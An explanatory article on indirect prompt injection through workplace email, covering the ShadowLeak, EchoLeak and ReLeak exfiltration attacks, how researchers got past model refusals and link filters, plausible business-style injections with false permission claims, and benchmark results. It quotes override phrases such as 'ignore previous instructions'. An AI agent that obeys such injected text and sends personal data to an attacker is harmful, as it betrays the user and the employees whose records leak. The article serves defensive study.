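# Prompt injection in ordinary workplace messages, and why input classifiers miss it

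## How an email can give orders to an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which writes by predicting the next piece of text. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers have known about the problem since 2022. At first the damage was mostly embarrassing output, because the models could only produce text. Companies have since connected them to mailboxes, browsers and internal databases. A language model that carries out tasks by calling tools like these is called an agent. An agent that reads email is unusually exposed because anyone who knows the address can send it text.

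### One request, step by step

Take an HR manager whose agent can search her mail, read it, send replies and open web pages. One morning she types: go through today's emails about new starters and do what each one needs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, break the work of an agent into a loop of six steps. For the HR manager the loop runs like this:

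1. The agent receives the system prompt, which is the standing instructions from the agent's developer, together with the manager's request.
2. It may fetch background from a company database. Some agents skip this.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do first. Some agents skip this too.
4. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings: search mail, today's date, "new starter".
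5. Ordinary software outside the model runs the search.
6. That software adds the result, the full text of three emails, to everything the model has in front of it, and the loop goes back to the database lookup.

On the second pass, the model writes its next tool call based on all the text so far, including the three emails. If a team leader has written that her new analyst needs a laptop, the agent emails the IT desk. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. The manager may see only a closing summary.

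An attacker can exploit that second pass without breaking into the mail server or guessing a password. A stranger's email arrives in the normal way, the search returns it, and its text becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its next action.

### Why the model cannot simply tell who is speaking

Older software can avoid this problem by keeping commands and data apart. A web shop looking up a customer in a database, for example, can use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's name separately. The database then never runs anything typed into the name field as a command. Language models have no equivalent. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there are no instructions and no data, "only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or a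 piece of one. The model receives the system prompt, the manager's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, with separators between them.

The separators do carry information. In the format that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes, the application assigns each message a role from outside, such as system, developer, user or tool, so the email reaches the model correctly labelled as coming from a tool. But nothing forces the model to act on that label. It learns to do so in training, which OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes. Roles are ranked from system at the top through developer and user to tool. Trainers generate conversations in which a lower-ranking message contradicts a higher-ranking one, and reward the model for following the higher. One round of this raised a small model's score on a test of conflicts between developer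 and user from 0.76 to 0.91, while its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. That is real progress, but training doesn't guarantee the separation as parameterised queries do by construction, so an attacker can look for cases where the model fails.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how weak a role label can be. They built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model has assigned to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text under different role labels so that the probes wouldn't learn style. They then put users' words from 200 real conversations under the tool label. In four models, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool, so the models were going by how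 the text sounded rather than by its label.

The misreading also correlated with the attack's success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the text as least user-like to 70% where they measured it as most user-like. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

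Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. The HR manager's agent is allowed to open personnel files and the stranger isn't, so the stranger tries to get the agent to open them. Developers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but David C thinks they can only reduce it in language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies.

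### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 model, told to translate a sentence, instead followed a contrary instruction inside it. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into one string, and Willison saw the resemblance to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He hoped for the same fix, which was to keep instructions and data in separate slots. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing language model architecture.

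Two months after Willison's post, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied goal hijacking, which turns the model to a different task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. All of this was direct prompt injection, in which the attacker personally types the input to the model.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, document or email and waits for someone else's model to retrieve it. The victim is the person using the model, whose system the attacker never touches. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat and other systems. They also predicted the HR manager's case fairly exactly, describing assistants that read an email containing instructions, look up personal data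 and send it on.

In April 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out, in Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, that many chat applications automatically fetch any link in a message. If an injected instruction makes the model add private text to a link, the fetch sends that text to whoever owns the address. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues sorted, 20 concern indirect injection and 17 concern direct injection.

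### What the manager authorised

An agent sometimes has to act on what an email says. The HR manager told the agent to do what each email needs, and a rule against acting on anything written in an email would have blocked the laptop order she wanted.

The delegation is what the user has actually authorised the agent to do. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, tool outputs have no authority by default, but a user can give them some, explicitly or implicitly. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature, for example, presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. The agent therefore has to use judgement. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version of the rules with one organised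 around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

Wang and colleagues call a job like the HR manager's a context-dependent task, because the right next step depends on what the agent finds while working. "Pay my latest bill" is another, since the payee and the amount are in the bill. These tasks are a large part of why people want agents, but they also give attackers the most opportunity. The HR manager's request is close to one that OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against, "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The article explains that so much latitude makes it easier for hidden malicious content to mislead the model.

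OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that an attack requires both a source and a sink, terms borrowed from conventional security analysis. A source is a place where an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink is an action that does harm if the attacker steers it. Here the inbox is the source. Sending mail is a sink, and so is opening a web address, since the address itself can carry data out. The same deceptive email is much less dangerous to an agent that can read the inbox but cannot send anything out.

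### The filter in front of the agent

An input classifier is a separate program, typically a small model trained on labelled examples, that marks incoming text as an attack or as harmless before the agent reads it. Vendors also sell it as an "AI firewall" or guardrail. In the HR manager's case, the classifier would score each of the three emails the mail search returns, and the software would withhold from the agent any email whose score is too high.

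People have proposed using a second AI to look for injections since the attack was named. Willison reported such proposals in 2022 and passed on an example in which the text being checked included a note telling the detector to report nothing, and the detector did as instructed.

Tests of such a filter or the agent behind it use four measures, which can be defined using a hypothetical inbox of 100 emails, 90 harmless and 10 malicious. Eight of the malicious emails contain blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions, while the other two read like routine office business. The classifier flags the eight blunt attacks, misses the other two, and wrongly flags nine harmless emails.

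Recall is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Both depend on the cut-off the operator sets. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a classifier's performance without setting a cut-off. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a test set contains 90 harmless emails and ten attacks, eight blunt and two office-style. Pairing each attack with each harmless email gives 900 pairs. If every blunt attack outscores every harmless email, the classifier ranks 720 pairs correctly. If each office-style attack outscores only half of the harmless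 emails, that adds another 90. The AUROC is 810 out of 900, or 0.90, which looks good. But on the office-style attacks alone, the classifier ranks 90 of 180 pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. A single AUROC for a mixed set of attacks can completely hide poor performance on one type.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If the agent has no filter and obeys four of the ten malicious emails, the rate is 40%. With the filter back in place, only the two office-style attacks reach the agent, and it obeys one of them. The rate is then 10% of all attempts, or 50% of the attacks that reached the agent. Either figure can be useful, but readers need to know which one a test uses.

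### From commands to office prose

The two emails that got past the toy filter reflect a real change in how attackers write. According to OpenAI, early models would often follow direct instructions that an attacker had edited into a Wikipedia article. As models got better at ignoring such instructions, attackers adapted. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a con artist gets people to do harm by giving them a believable reason. Its example, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, is disguised as a follow-up about HR paperwork. This kind of attack is a contextually plausible injection, meaning that it reads as ordinary business content, fits the agent's task, and contains no telltale phrase such as "ignore previous instructions".

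OpenAI bases this on its own experience and publishes one example with no counts, so it is hard to tell what share of attacks now look like this. The shift is still plausible. Three months earlier, David C had warned against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker has endless ways to reword them. The comparison with fraud was not new either. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI post from that December which likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

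In the March 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that AI firewalls do not usually catch these fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

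## The fake HR email that made ChatGPT leak employee data

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI printed the opening of an HR email that researchers at the web security company Radware wrote in 2025. They aimed it at Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail and let it search the web in the same session, which gives an attacker both a source and a sink. Radware named the attack ShadowLeak.

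### A follow-up about a restructuring

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attacker who wants an employee's name and home address, which are in a genuine HR message in the victim's mailbox. The attacker emails the victim about action items for a restructuring package. The email reads as a follow-up to materials the victim supposedly raised at a meeting the previous Thursday, and it lists routine management tasks, such as finishing role descriptions and checking budgets with finance. One task concerns an employee's record, and there the researchers inserted their central falsehood, that the recipient's AI assistant had full authorisation to look the employee up in a compliance system at a given web address.

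The attack takes effect only when the victim uses the agent. In Radware's example, the victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source that could have information about a new employee process. The request is innocent and very broad, and it doesn't mention a restructuring, a compliance check or an outside website. Deep Research reads both the genuine HR message and the fake one. It takes the name and address from the genuine message, then follows the fake one's instructions and opens the URL with those details attached. The attacker runs the server at that URL and receives the data.

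That last step can look like ordinary reading to the agent, because Deep Research opens web pages all the time and the email presents this page as one more source for the report. But to look anything up, the agent first has to send the employee's details to the page, which leaks them.

Radware calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim never has to open the email or follow a link. The victim does have to start the agent with web access switched on and give it a task broad enough to reach the attacker's message. The agent showed nothing on the screen, and it opened the address from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's employer had no outgoing traffic of its own to inspect.

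### Persuading the model, then getting the tool to act

Radware arrived at this email only after several attempts had failed. The first version told the agent outright to send personal data to an outside address, and the agent blocked the request as malicious. The next version presented the transfer as something the user had asked for, but the agent detected the inconsistency and refused again. Several rewordings of the request also failed.

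The researchers wrote that convincing the model the task was legitimate had been "relatively easy", and that the real difficulty was getting the agent to carry out a suspicious command. The agent flagged the attacker's address and searched for it online instead of opening it. When it did try to open the address, the request often failed, which Radware attributed to further restrictions on suspicious addresses. Some requests went through without the employee's details. The researchers dealt with these obstacles one at a time, using the part of the model's reasoning that the product displayed to follow what it was doing at each stage. In the version that finally worked, the model also accepted a claim that disguising the personal data was a security measure. It disguised the data before sending it, so the software that made the request received only a harmless-looking string.

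"Relatively easy" seems inconsistent with the early refusals. Most likely, the model refused when the pretext was vague and complied when it was detailed, and from then on its refusals were no longer the main obstacle. Radware doesn't report how many refusals occurred at each stage, so the phrase records the researchers' impression, though it is still informative. Radware found that the restrictions around the tool blocked an action on one run and allowed it on another, but even these inconsistent restrictions were harder for the researchers to get past than the model's own refusals.

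A shorter advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), has better evidence that the office story itself mattered. A simple instruction with a plain web address worked in roughly half of repeated runs. These runs presumably came at a later stage than the blunt requests that failed outright, though Radware doesn't explain this. The success rate improved considerably when the researchers added urgency and made the address look like part of a compliance check. The model's reasoning then treated the request as an urgent HR compliance task. Radware reports the two changes together, so it is unclear how much the compliance story contributed on its own.

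### Instructions that only the agent sees

Radware points out that the attackers could also hide the instructions in the email's formatting, in type too small or too pale for a person to notice. A victim who opened the message would see a harmless note, while the agent would read all of it. The hidden text only has to get the model to follow the instructions, which is the purpose of the claims about authorisation and compliance.

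Hiding text can work against the attacker, because software can detect invisible text and strip it from an email before an agent reads it. Radware recommends doing this, but warns that it is far less effective against an agent that an attacker has manipulated into acting for them. If the attacker leaves the same instructions in plain view, the software has nothing to remove.

### From report to fix

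Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes outsiders' security findings to companies. Bugcrowd forwarded the report to OpenAI the next day, when Radware also added a more reliable variant of the email. By Radware's account, OpenAI fixed the problem in early August without telling the researchers. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. OpenAI has since added a check on what Deep Research sends to outside addresses.

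The employee in the demonstration was part of a Radware test. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, a partly machine-written entry in an AI incident database, records no confirmed exploitation by real attackers.

### 100% or 50%

Radware reports that the final version of its email succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, while OpenAI reports a 50% success rate for the email it printed. The user's prompt in OpenAI's test is almost word for word the example in Radware's account, so it doesn't explain the difference.

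The two companies may have tested different emails. Radware had several working variants, and OpenAI printed only the first part of the one it used. That part contains the compliance story, so OpenAI was probably not testing the plain version that worked half the time for Radware, even though OpenAI's email also worked half the time. The agent may also have changed between the tests, but OpenAI doesn't say when it ran its own.

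Neither company states how many runs it made, which matters most for the reported 100% success rate. An attack that works 74% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so if Radware's "repeated tests" were ten runs, the true rate could be well below 100%.

Both figures also depend on conditions that favor the attacker. The agent has access to mail and the web, the inbox already contains a genuine HR email, and the user makes a request that leads the agent to both messages. A criminal emailing strangers would often miss one of these conditions, so neither figure estimates how often such an email would work in practice. Even the lower figure is serious for a company whose staff use agents this way. At that rate, if 20 employees with both emails in their inboxes made that request, an attacker could expect data from about ten of them.

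### A claim about filters without a test

Both success rates measure only what the agent did after the email reached it. No one has published a test of whether an input classifier would have stopped the email first. Radware describes the model's safety training and the restrictions on its browsing tool, but does not describe a filter that screens incoming mail.

That leaves OpenAI's statement that AI firewalls do not usually catch such attacks. OpenAI sees many attacks on its products and may well be right. But it doesn't name a firewall, report recall or describe a trial, so the statement is an expert opinion about a whole class of attacks and can't replace a test result for this one.

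A good classifier might catch this particular email. The sender refers to the recipient's assistant several times, insists that the assistant has permission, and presses it to keep trying until it succeeds. A colleague chasing paperwork for a restructuring would have little reason to write any of that. A filter trained on enough similar examples could learn to treat those features as warning signs, even though the sender never tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions.

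### EchoLeak and the classifier in Microsoft's Copilot

EchoLeak, an attack made public three months before ShadowLeak, comes closer to testing input classifiers because its target had them. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Microsoft had placed classifiers in front of the model to stop indirect prompt injection, which it calls a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, got an email past the classifiers.

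The email got past the input classifier by addressing its instructions to the person receiving it, according to Ravia (2025) in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. It never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. It covered routine HR subjects such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot might retrieve it when an employee asked about any of them. It also asked the recipient never to refer to the email, citing compliance reasons. Copilot followed that instruction too and left the email out of the sources for its answer.

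After Copilot retrieved the email, the model put sensitive information from its context into a web address in its answer. The user's application then fetched that address automatically, as if loading an image, a weakness Rehberger had described in 2023. Microsoft had two further defences. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing a link. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request.

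In *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025) write that the classifier would have flagged a blunt command to ignore previous instructions. If so, the attack got past the classifier because of its wording. But they take their account of the attack from Aim Labs and do not report testing the blunt command, so their study does not independently confirm this.

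Microsoft confirmed the flaw. Its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft did not discuss the classifier, so the explanation of how the email got past it comes from the people who found the flaw, who also sell protection against it. It is harder to doubt that the email did get past, since the attack depended on its reaching the model.

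Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after the advisory.

EchoLeak is a documented miss by a classifier in a widely used product. It doesn't show how often that classifier missed, because a single email could get through whether recall was 20% or 99%. The email had ordinary HR headings, but its text also contained a clue that the classifier missed. One sentence told the reader to pick out the most sensitive information from the surrounding documents and earlier messages. Ravia calls this the "core red flag" of the attack, because an email from outside the company was directing the use of data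 from inside it.

Ravia considers such emails very hard to detect but not impossible. He blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since injections can come in almost any topic, tone or language. More data might help with an email like this one, but it would help much less with one whose wording contains no clue.

### Copilot again, and the first criminal campaigns

A year later, on 3 December 2026, the same team, by then working as Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot with an email that the victim never opens (Simonovich, *ReLeak*, 2026). As before, the theft begins when the user asks Copilot for something legitimate and Copilot retrieves the message. The data then leaves through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code that Copilot runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates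 Microsoft's fixes to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and reports that Cato knew of no exploitation.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that all three attacks got past Copilot's defences against prompt injection. He quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. ReLeak is good evidence that Copilot was still vulnerable to hostile email in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence about plausible wording, because Faisal describes the emails as carrying hidden instructions.

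Security researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations and reported them to the companies concerned. In the second half of 2026, evidence appeared that criminals had taken up the idea. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

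A campaign that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October 2026 made the fullest use of ordinary business content. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity firm. The senders posed as chief executives or co-founders of the target company, invented earlier replies to make the message look like part of a running conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Each email also contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent that might summarise or act on it.

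The invoice emails in this campaign used a plausible story to persuade the controller, who could approve the payment, and carried a separate hidden message for the agent. ShadowLeak used its office story to persuade the agent itself. A filter that looks for invisible text would therefore have a fair chance of catching the invoice emails. They are real attacks on real companies, but their arrival in an inbox proves only that someone attempted the attack.

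## What makes a malicious message look legitimate to an agent

An email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to question the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. Finance staff get requests by email all day, so a request alone is little evidence of an attack. The agent has to judge whether the head of department really approved the refund. It may pay a thief if it believes the claim, or leave an employee out of pocket if it ignores it.

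To work out which facts matter in such cases, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004.

### Contextual integrity

The theory holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting as well as its content. A hospital laboratory can properly send the same blood test result to a patient's doctor but not to her employer. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person whose information it is), the information type (such as a test result or a home address) and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition that permits the flow, such as consent, a legal duty or a professional role.

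Earlier researchers had used the theory to judge what a language model may disclose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to what an agent may do. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The information type then includes the kind of action, and the transmission principle becomes the user's delegation.

The table applies this to a request like the one in ShadowLeak, in which an email asks an HR manager's agent to look up a new employee in an outside compliance system.

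| Parameter | What the email asserts | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company's compliance team is asking. | Someone on that team wrote the email, and the team may ask for personnel records. |
| Receiver | The details go to a compliance system. | The company, or a contractor it has cleared to hold such data, runs the server at that address. |
| Subject | The request concerns one new employee with an incomplete record. | The record is incomplete, and the company may use this employee's data for the check. |
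| Information type | This is a routine lookup of a name and home address. | The check needs both details, and making it discloses them to nobody else. |
| Transmission principle | The manager's assistant already has authorisation. | The manager, or someone entitled to decide for her, has authorised the agent to send these details to this receiver. |

The attacker writes everything in the middle column, and the email can read perfectly well with the whole right-hand column false.

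Older attacks also fit the scheme. An attacker who adds a fake system label to an email misrepresents the sender, and one who tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions claims authority he lacks. Because the scheme fits nearly every attack, it doesn't explain why some succeed and others fail. It is more useful as a checklist for identifying which fact to verify.

Verifying all five parameters may still not be enough. Nissenbaum's theory lets people revise a norm after weighing the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. An agent has to make a similar judgement when its instructions don't cover a situation, and an attacker can target that judgement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. The sender doesn't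 claim to have permission. If the story is true, confirming the meeting serves the user, and a good human assistant might well do it.

One email can also contain two requests that need separate decisions. A colleague might ask the agent to log a ticket, which the user has authorised, and to confirm a deal with a supplier, which she hasn't. An agent that treats permission for the ticket as permission for the deal makes a mistake, even if nobody lied to it.

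The theory doesn't determine which norm is right, and both companies and reasonable people disagree over questions such as who may see a home address. Users also tend to delegate tasks in casual, ambiguous language, so even an agent that reasons well may have little to compare a request with. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn against mistaking the framework for a solution.

### Eight false claims about permission

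For their experiments, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write business emails containing a false claim about permission. They allowed eight kinds of claim, all aimed at the transmission principle:

- User approval: the user has already agreed.
- Policy: a company rule allows it.
- Manager approval: a named manager has cleared it.
- Prior agreement: the two sides settled the matter earlier.
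- Role: the sender's job entitles them to ask.
- Automated workflow: the agent is already part of a process that does this.
- Deadline: time is short, and approval is already in place.
- What colleagues have done: other people's assistants have already complied.

The malicious messages were not allowed to tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions or otherwise address it as a model. The sender only states that permission exists, and the agent concludes that it may act.

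Each claim in the email needs a different check. The user can usually confirm her own approval from memory, but a policy has to be looked up in the staff handbook. A staff directory would show that a compliance officer exists, but not that she wrote the email. The claim that other departments have already sent their records authorises nothing, even if it is true. They may have had good reasons or bad ones, or the same attacker may have fooled them. A genuine deadline doesn't grant permission either. An agent could therefore verify every statement in an email and still go wrong by treating a true statement as authorisation.

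Attackers can combine these claims, as Radware did in ShadowLeak. But the list of eight comes from instructions for creating test data, so it doesn't show how often criminals use each one.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

False claims are most useful to an attacker in context-dependent tasks, such as paying the latest bill, because the agent has to rely on what it reads. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such tasks.

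Let *q* be the user's request, *C* everything the agent has read so far that could affect its decision, and *a* its next action. The agent chooses *a* = π(*q*, *C*), where π is its decision process. A task is context-dependent if the correct *a* depends on *C*. An attacker alters one item in *C*, ideally the one the decision depends on, and succeeds if the agent's action then differs, in a way that matters to the task, from the one it would otherwise have taken.

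If *q* alone determined the action, as in "send $500 to this account", the agent could safely ignore any instructions in what it read. But an agent that ignored the instructions in the HR manager's emails would never order the laptop.

Wang and colleagues found that none of the five existing test suites they reviewed contained tasks of this kind, so they built one, called AgentPI. It has 200 test cases in simulated banking, travel, office and chat settings, with 66 tools between them. Each case pairs one of five kinds of decision with an attack on that decision. In an HR department, the five pairs might look like this:

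| Decision | What the manager asks | What the attacker's text does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Look up a new starter's record. | Gets the agent to use the email tool and send the record out. |
| Parameter filling | Pay the training company's latest invoice. | Replaces the bank account number. |
| Conditional branch | If the background check has cleared, send the contract. | States falsely that the check has cleared. |
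| Calculation | Order laptops from the cheapest of three suppliers. | Misstates a price, so that the wrong supplier comes out cheapest. |
| Delegated authority | Follow the onboarding checklist in this file. | Adds an item that no onboarding checklist should contain. |

In the three middle rows, the attacker doesn't need any of the eight claims about permission, because the manager did authorise a payment, a contract and an order. The attacker lies about a fact that her instruction depends on.

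Wang and colleagues conclude that the common definition of prompt injection, as data that the model mistakes for an instruction, is incomplete. In the invoice case, the agent copies an account number from an untrusted document into a trusted payment, as the manager asked, without mistaking any data for an instruction. Criminals were sending companies invoices with false bank details long before AI agents existed, and it is hard to say where that fraud ends and prompt injection begins. Wang and colleagues also leave open where advertising ends and an attack begins. A seller's web page that calls its product the best can steer an agent, but few people would call that an attack.

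AgentPI sorts attacks by the decision they change rather than by how natural they sound. Its published example of an attack on tool choice is a blunt command to ignore what came before, so not all AgentPI results come from tests with plausible office messages. According to Weng and colleagues, Wang's team didn't release the test suite. Weng and colleagues' own suite, AgentLure, is larger, with 320 cases, and adds attacks that arrive through an agent's stored memory, its installed add-ons or messages from other agents.

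### When the attacker uses the right tool

Switching tools leaves the clearest trace of the five attacks. The manager asked for a lookup, but the log shows an outgoing email. A supervisor or a simple program could spot the mismatch without reading the record that caused it.

The invoice attack leaves no such mismatch. The manager asked for a payment, and the log shows one payment, made with the payment tool, for the amount on the invoice. Only the account number is wrong, and the obvious check, comparing it with the invoice, won't catch the error because the attacker put that number on the invoice.

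In a related case from Weng and colleagues, an electricity bill carries an added note asking for the same amount again, to a second account, as a service charge. A defence called ToolFilter reads the user's request, decides which tools the task needs, and blocks the rest. Paying a bill needs the payment tool, so ToolFilter allows it, and the second payment goes through as well. ShadowLeak had the same advantage, since the user wanted Deep Research to open web pages. In tests by Wang and colleagues, too, the strictest defences stopped nearly all tool switches but did little against altered details.

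These attacks are hard, but not impossible, to spot from the log. A company that keeps its suppliers' bank details on file can compare the account numbers, and a second payment on the same bill should look odd. Both checks require information that the attacker didn't supply, and the first fails for a supplier the company has never paid before.

### Attackers who have read earlier conversations

An attacker can also use true facts to make a malicious request plausible. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can read an ordinary conversation between a user and an agent but can't change it. Later, the attacker gets one message into something the agent reads, and cites a real detail from the conversation as a reason for an action the user never authorised. For example, if a transfer failed last week, the message might offer to fix it by sending the money to a new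 account. The record would confirm that the transfer failed, but not that the user wants the money to go to that account.

Han and colleagues tested their attack on two established sets of simulated agent tasks. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate rose from 40.8% with the test suite's own attack to 87.3% with theirs. On AgentDojo, it rose from 20.3% to 33.8%, but was 74.7% in banking and only 21.1% in office work. In their abstract, they give the attack success rate on AgentDojo as 67.4%, but in their results table that number is the share of cases in which the agent still completed the user's own task.

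A separate comparison on AgentDojo suggests that persuasive rewriting contributed more to the attacks' success than reading the conversation did. The full attack succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 38.0% when attackers used the rewriting without access to the conversation and 24.6% when they had neither. The rewriting therefore added about 13 percentage points, and the conversation about 7 more. Han and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins for these figures, so the smaller gain could be partly noise. ChatInject, an earlier attack that imitates chat formatting, also came within two percentage points of their attack's success rate on both test suites.

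Keeping conversations private is worthwhile for a company but offers limited protection, since an attacker who has read none of them can still do most of the damage. It is uncertain how well the numbers apply to products in daily use, because a language model wrote the conversations, each only five messages long, and the tests included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Success also varied by model, from 11.2% to 41.1% across the four that Han and colleagues compared on AgentDojo.

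### How people respond to similar emails

OpenAI compares these attacks to the tricks con artists play on people. Companies have plenty of data on such tricks, because many send their own staff fake phishing emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed one such programme at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The study covered 19,789 employees and ten different fake emails, which the provider sent in eight monthly rounds in 2023. Employees failed if they clicked the link in the email.

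Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on either of two emails supposedly from IT that warned of an account problem. Nearly 31% clicked on an HR announcement about vacation and sick leave, and 28% on an HR notice about a new dress code. Counting each email equally, the four supposedly from HR had an average click rate of 19%, compared with 8% for the other six.

The HR label alone doesn't explain the difference. An HR email about enrolling for benefits drew only 7.6%, less than two emails that weren't from HR, a fake request to review a document (9.6%) and a fake speeding ticket (18.6%). Four HR emails are too few to show which feature made two of them so effective.

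The Phish Scale from NIST, the US standards institute, rates how hard a fake email is for people to detect. It considers the number of visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes, and how well the story suits the people who receive it, which NIST calls "premise alignment". The elements of premise alignment include whether the email mimics a workplace process, is relevant to the workplace, matches other current events, and makes people worry about not clicking. These come close to describing a prompt injection that is plausible in context.

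*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested the scale on 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm and found that 7.0% clicked on easy-to-detect emails and 15.0% on hard-to-detect ones. The hard emails had both fewer warning signs and a better story, so the study can't separate the two effects. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) studied the warning signs alone, with more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Its preliminary survey results show no difference in clicking between types of warning sign. This is consistent with the story mattering more than the warning signs, but doesn't establish that it does.

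### Where the comparison with people fails

The percentages for people and agents measure different things, so it is a coincidence that the 31% click rate on the vacation email is close to the 34% attack success rate on AgentDojo. An employee who clicks a link has taken one step and may still notice something wrong before typing in a password. An attack on an agent counts as a success only when the agent has done what the attacker wanted.

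Employees also protect one another. At Walmart, 16.8% of recipients reported the fake email, more than twice the 7.2% who clicked. Rozema and Davis counted each fake email separately for each training group and found that someone reported the email before anyone fell for it in 36% to 55% of cases. A security team can use an early report to delete the message from everyone else's inbox. An agent that declines to follow a suspicious email doesn't protect anyone else unless a developer has given it a way to report the email.

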